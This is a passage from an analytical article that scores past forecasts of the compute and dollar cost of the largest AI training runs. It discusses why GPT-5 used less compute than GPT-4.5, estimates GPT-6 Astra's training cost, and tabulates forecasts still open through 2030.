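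These statements look like the least accurate forecasts since 2018, even though insiders see chip orders and budgets that outsiders don't. The most expensive known model from the first period is GPT-4.5, at about $390 million. For 2025 and 2026, nobody has published an estimate above $500 million, and Anthropic's models seem to have cost much less. Amodei may have been counting more than the final training run, and he was also raising money for Anthropic, whose investors needed to believe in very large budgets.

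| Forecast | Method | Predicted | Outcome | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2018 | Trend in compute | 9 × 10^25 FLOP, May 2020 | 3.1 × 10^23 FLOP | 290 |
| Cotra, 2020 | Judgment about budgets | $1 billion, 2025 | $490 million | 2.0 |
| Cottier, 2023 | Trend in cost | $100 million, July 2025 | $490 million | 0.2 |
| Cottier, 2023 | Judgment about the starting cost | $380 million, 2025 | $490 million | 0.8 |
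| Cottier and colleagues, 2024 | Trend in cost | $310 million, July 2025 | $490 million | 0.6 |
| Amodei, April 2024 | Inside knowledge | About $1 billion, by early 2025 | $390 million | 2.6 |
| Amodei, April 2024 | Inside knowledge | $5–10 billion, 2025–2026 | At least $500 million | At most 10–20 |

Heim's 2023 warning, that the hardware for one model could cost more than US GDP by the mid-2030s, is too far off to score.

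No forecast in the table is bottom-up. Nobody seems to have published an estimate based on chip counts, hours and prices for a 2025 training run several years in advance, so the record can't show how well that method would have done.

### How much weight the scores can bear

Seven scores from five sources are very few, and four of the seven use the same outcome. If Epoch AI is wrong about Grok 4, those four forecasts all get the wrong score together. The earlier check on that model gave reasons to consider $800 million, from its FLOP, and $245 million, if it took half as many chip-hours as Epoch AI thinks:

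| If Grok 4 cost | Cotra, 2020 | Cottier, 2023 (judgment) | Cottier and colleagues, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| $245 million | 4.1 | 1.6 | 1.3 |
| $490 million | 2.0 | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| $800 million | 1.3 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

Cotra's judgment is the best of the three forecasts if the actual cost is taken to be $800 million, and the worst if it is taken to be $245 million. The data are good enough to distinguish a forecast that was right to within a factor of three from one that was wrong by a factor of 300, but not to rank the good ones.

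The outcome also depends on one unusual company, xAI. Lohn told Transformer, in *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, that xAI had spent heavily and "tried to brute force their way to a result". Without xAI, the most expensive known run in July 2025 would have been GPT-4.5, and the 2024 trend would score 0.8. GPT-4.5's cost is also uncertain. Epoch AI used about $200 million for its pretraining to illustrate a point about training methods, and at that figure Amodei's first score would be 5.

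The definition of cost changes the scores even more. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, was trained on more than 100,000 GPUs. If each GPU draws about 2 kilowatts, the hardware cost about $6 billion at the $30 billion per gigawatt cited earlier for computing equipment. If Amodei had meant the cost of buying a cluster, his forecast of $5 billion to $10 billion for 2025 and 2026 would have been right.

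The failure of *AI and Compute* also depends partly on what counts as training compute. Epoch AI's table now lists AlphaGo Zero at 6.5 × 10^20 FLOP, about 250 times less than OpenAI's figure. That gap is about what one would expect if the newer count leaves out the millions of games the program played against itself, which used nearly all of the compute. Starting from the lower figure and still doubling it every 3.4 months would have given a forecast of about 3.6 × 10^23 FLOP for May 2020, close to GPT-3's actual 3.1 × 10^23. This would have been luck, since the lower figure would also have made the fitted trend slower. Reinforcement learning now takes a growing share of training, so it matters again whether to count the compute a model spends generating its own attempts.

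### Why GPT-5 used less compute than GPT-4.5

Until 2025, each whole-number GPT generation had used about 100 times as much training compute as the one before. GPT-5, released in August 2025, broke the pattern and probably used less than GPT-4.5, which came out six months earlier. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) attributes this to a lack of time and to a way of improving models that needed less compute.

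The cheaper way was post-training, the work done on a model after pretraining, and in particular the reinforcement learning that produces reasoning models. Most language models had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. From about September 2024, new methods made extra post-training so effective that a developer could get the same performance with a tenth of the pretraining. In Epoch AI's illustration, a developer could match a model that used $200 million of pretraining and $2 million of post-training by spending $20 million on pretraining and $2 million on post-training, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million.

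OpenAI could in principle have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thinks this would have needed more experiments, data and time than OpenAI had, given that Anthropic's models were ahead at coding and customers had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023.

OpenAI was also short of chips. Josh You, a data analyst at Epoch AI, told the publication Transformer that OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs at the start of 2025. He said a training run of 10^27 FLOP, roughly what GPT-5 would have needed to keep up the pattern, would take at least 200,000 of them for about three months. The article cites an estimate that 44% of OpenAI's compute went to serving users. That would leave 280,000 GPUs for all research, and one run would have taken more than 70% of them. Josh You said that using so many of the GPUs for one run "would be pretty irresponsible".

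This is bottom-up reasoning, and it explains the break much better than any trend line could. It also shows that the old pattern had to end eventually. A hundredfold increase every two years requires computing capacity to grow tenfold each year, which You considers unrealistic. A hundredfold increase every three years requires it to grow almost fivefold each year, which might be feasible.

Among those who expected a slowdown, Lohn and Musser came closest to identifying its causes. They predicted that chip supply and the difficulty of running very large clusters would slow growth, and that developers would turn to better methods. Their timing was poor, because GPT-4 came before the slowdown and used ten times as much compute as any model in Epoch AI's table when they wrote. Cottier also expected a slowdown, but in spending growth in 2023, and based this forecast largely on intuition.

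OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever gave a different reason at the NeurIPS conference in December 2024, saying that pretraining as the field knew it would end because there is only one internet to train on. A shortage of text may yet limit training, but a shortage of chips fits this episode better, since OpenAI returned to larger runs once it had more chips.

GPT-5 broke the trend in OpenAI's compute but not in the cost of the most expensive run, as xAI had released Grok 4 a month earlier. By September 2025, most of the best-performing models since GPT-4 had used less than three times its compute, while the compute used in the largest runs had been growing fivefold a year. Some models, including Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth, used more compute without being clearly better. A trend fitted to the largest models would therefore have given a very different forecast for 2025 than one fitted to the best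 models.

Epoch AI estimates from press projections that OpenAI spent about $9 billion on research computing in 2025, up from $5 billion in 2024. Extending the cost trend of OpenAI's final training runs would have overestimated the cost of GPT-5's final run, but a forecast that the company's spending would rise would have been right.

### Whether GPT-6 resumed the trend

In the same September 2025 analysis, Epoch AI expected the saving to be temporary. By one estimate, developers could increase post-training tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training that started at 1% of pretraining would match it in eight months, and after that, tripling post-training would cost about as much as tripling the whole run. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would need much more compute than GPT-5 and probably more than GPT-4.5.

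OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on September 3, 2026 (Fried, 2026, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*). Before the launch, Aidan Clark, a vice president of research at OpenAI, said the company had pretrained the model on more than 100,000 GPUs at the Stargate site in Texas (吕, 2026, *超十万张GPU训练之后，OpenAI新模型仍面临安全挑战*). 吕 calls this OpenAI's largest training project so far.

OpenAI gave no FLOP figure, but the number of GPUs allows a rough check. GPT-4.5's 185 million H100-hours come to about 2.3 × 10^26 FLOP at 35% utilization. If the Texas GPUs have the same peak speed as those Reflection AI used for Beam (2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second), 100,000 of them would pass that total in about five weeks at 35% utilization, or nine and a half weeks at Beam's 18%. Frontier runs usually last longer than either, so Epoch AI's prediction almost certainly held.

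It is less clear whether compute returned to its old growth rate. If compute had grown four- to fivefold a year since GPT-4.5, OpenAI's largest training run would have reached about 2 to 3 × 10^27 FLOP by September 2026. A run that size would take 100,000 GPUs at least nine months at 35% utilization with 16-bit numbers. OpenAI could have finished sooner by using 8-bit numbers or many more GPUs. If it did neither, growth resumed at a slower rate and GPT-6 Astra is below the old trend line.

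### Forecasts still open

Several forecasts will soon reach their target dates. They appear in Lee (2025), in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs*, in Epoch AI's *Can AI scaling continue through 2030*, and in Epoch AI's projection of how many models will pass given compute thresholds.

| Source | Forecast | Due |
|---|---|---|
| Cottier and colleagues | The largest runs cost more than $1 billion | 2027 |
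| You | No new pretraining run of 10^27 FLOP until 2027 | January 2027 |
| Epoch AI | About 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP | January 2027 |
| Amodei | Models that cost $10 billion or more | 2027 |
| Lee | One site can do over 225 GPT-4-scale runs a month | End of 2027 |
| Epoch AI | More than 200 notable models above 10^26 FLOP | January 2030 |
| *Can AI scaling continue through 2030* | A run of about 2 × 10^29 FLOP is likely possible | 2030 |
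| Heim | Hardware for one model could cost more than US GDP | Mid-2030s |

GPT-6 Astra may already have fulfilled the forecast of a billion-dollar training run, depending on how its cost is calculated. Suppose pretraining used 100,000 GPUs for four months. The hardware would have lost about $640 million of its $6 billion value, and electricity would bring the amortized cost to about $700 million, compared with $860 million on the trend from GPT-4. Renting the same GPUs for that time would have cost $1.6 billion at $5.45 an hour, the median advertised price for the newest chips in November 2026. Both totals leave out reinforcement learning. Cottier and colleagues forecast amortized cost, so the lower total is the right comparison, and it could easily pass $1 billion if the run was longer or the cluster larger.

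You's forecast looks likely to prove correct. On the same assumptions, 100,000 GPUs would need almost five months to perform 10^27 operations, and no developer has announced a run that size.

The count of 30 models will be hard to verify. The first model above 10^26 FLOP in Epoch AI's data was Grok 3, in February 2025, and Kaplan disclosed that most of 2026's Claude models stayed under that threshold, which rules out some obvious candidates. Epoch AI searched for models above a lower threshold, 10^25 FLOP, partly by using their benchmark scores. At 10^26 FLOP, the same method could wrongly include efficient models that were trained with less compute.

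Lee forecast capacity, which satellite images and company filings make easier to check. In December 2025 the largest data center could do more than 20 GPT-4-scale runs a month. Lee expected Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin to be capable of over 225 a month by the end of 2027, or about 4.7 × 10^27 FLOP. A nine-month run there would reach about 4 × 10^28 FLOP, about a tenth of what the largest run in mid-2030 would need if compute keeps growing fourfold a year from Grok 4. Epoch AI's 2030 study is also about what is feasible. It found that campuses of 1 to 5 gigawatts could support runs of 10^28 to 3 × 10^29 FLOP, but it did not thoroughly analyze whether anyone would pay for such a run.

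The largest estimate in circulation comes from Deutsche Bank's research institute, which estimated in October 2026 that the hardware for a training run for human-level AI would cost about $900 billion, according to 新浪网's *德银：2030年或迎来超级智能时代 但AI投资回报并不依赖AGI实现* (2026). The bank assumed that training such a model takes 10^30 FLOP and calculated that finishing in four months would require about 7.8 million of Nvidia's Vera Rubin chips and 26 gigawatts of power. If current trends continue, it expects that by 2030 the hardware will cost $200 billion and one run about $20 billion.

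The bank's 2030 figures agree closely with the amortization formula. At a depreciation rate of 0.32 a year, $200 billion of hardware loses $21 billion in value in four months. The $900 billion cluster would lose $96 billion, and electricity at $0.08 per kilowatt-hour would add about $6 billion. On the bank's assumptions, a run on today's chips would therefore cost roughly $100 billion, a ninth of the headline number.

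Those assumptions require each chip to sustain an optimistic speed of about 1.2 × 10^16 operations per second for the whole four months. That is 35% of the speed Nvidia advertises for training with 4-bit numbers, but developers have mostly trained with 8-bit or 16-bit numbers. The chips run about half as fast with 8-bit numbers, which would double the bank's estimate to around 16 million chips and $1.8 trillion.

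The 10^30 FLOP figure is also an assumption, and the bank doesn't predict that anyone will build superintelligence. Its base case is that AI stays economically important without such a breakthrough, as 张 notes in *生存还是毁灭？*. The $20 billion can still serve as a conditional forecast for 2030. It is close to the $24 billion that the 2.4-fold trend gives for mid-2030, and far below the $375 billion from the 3.5-fold trend.
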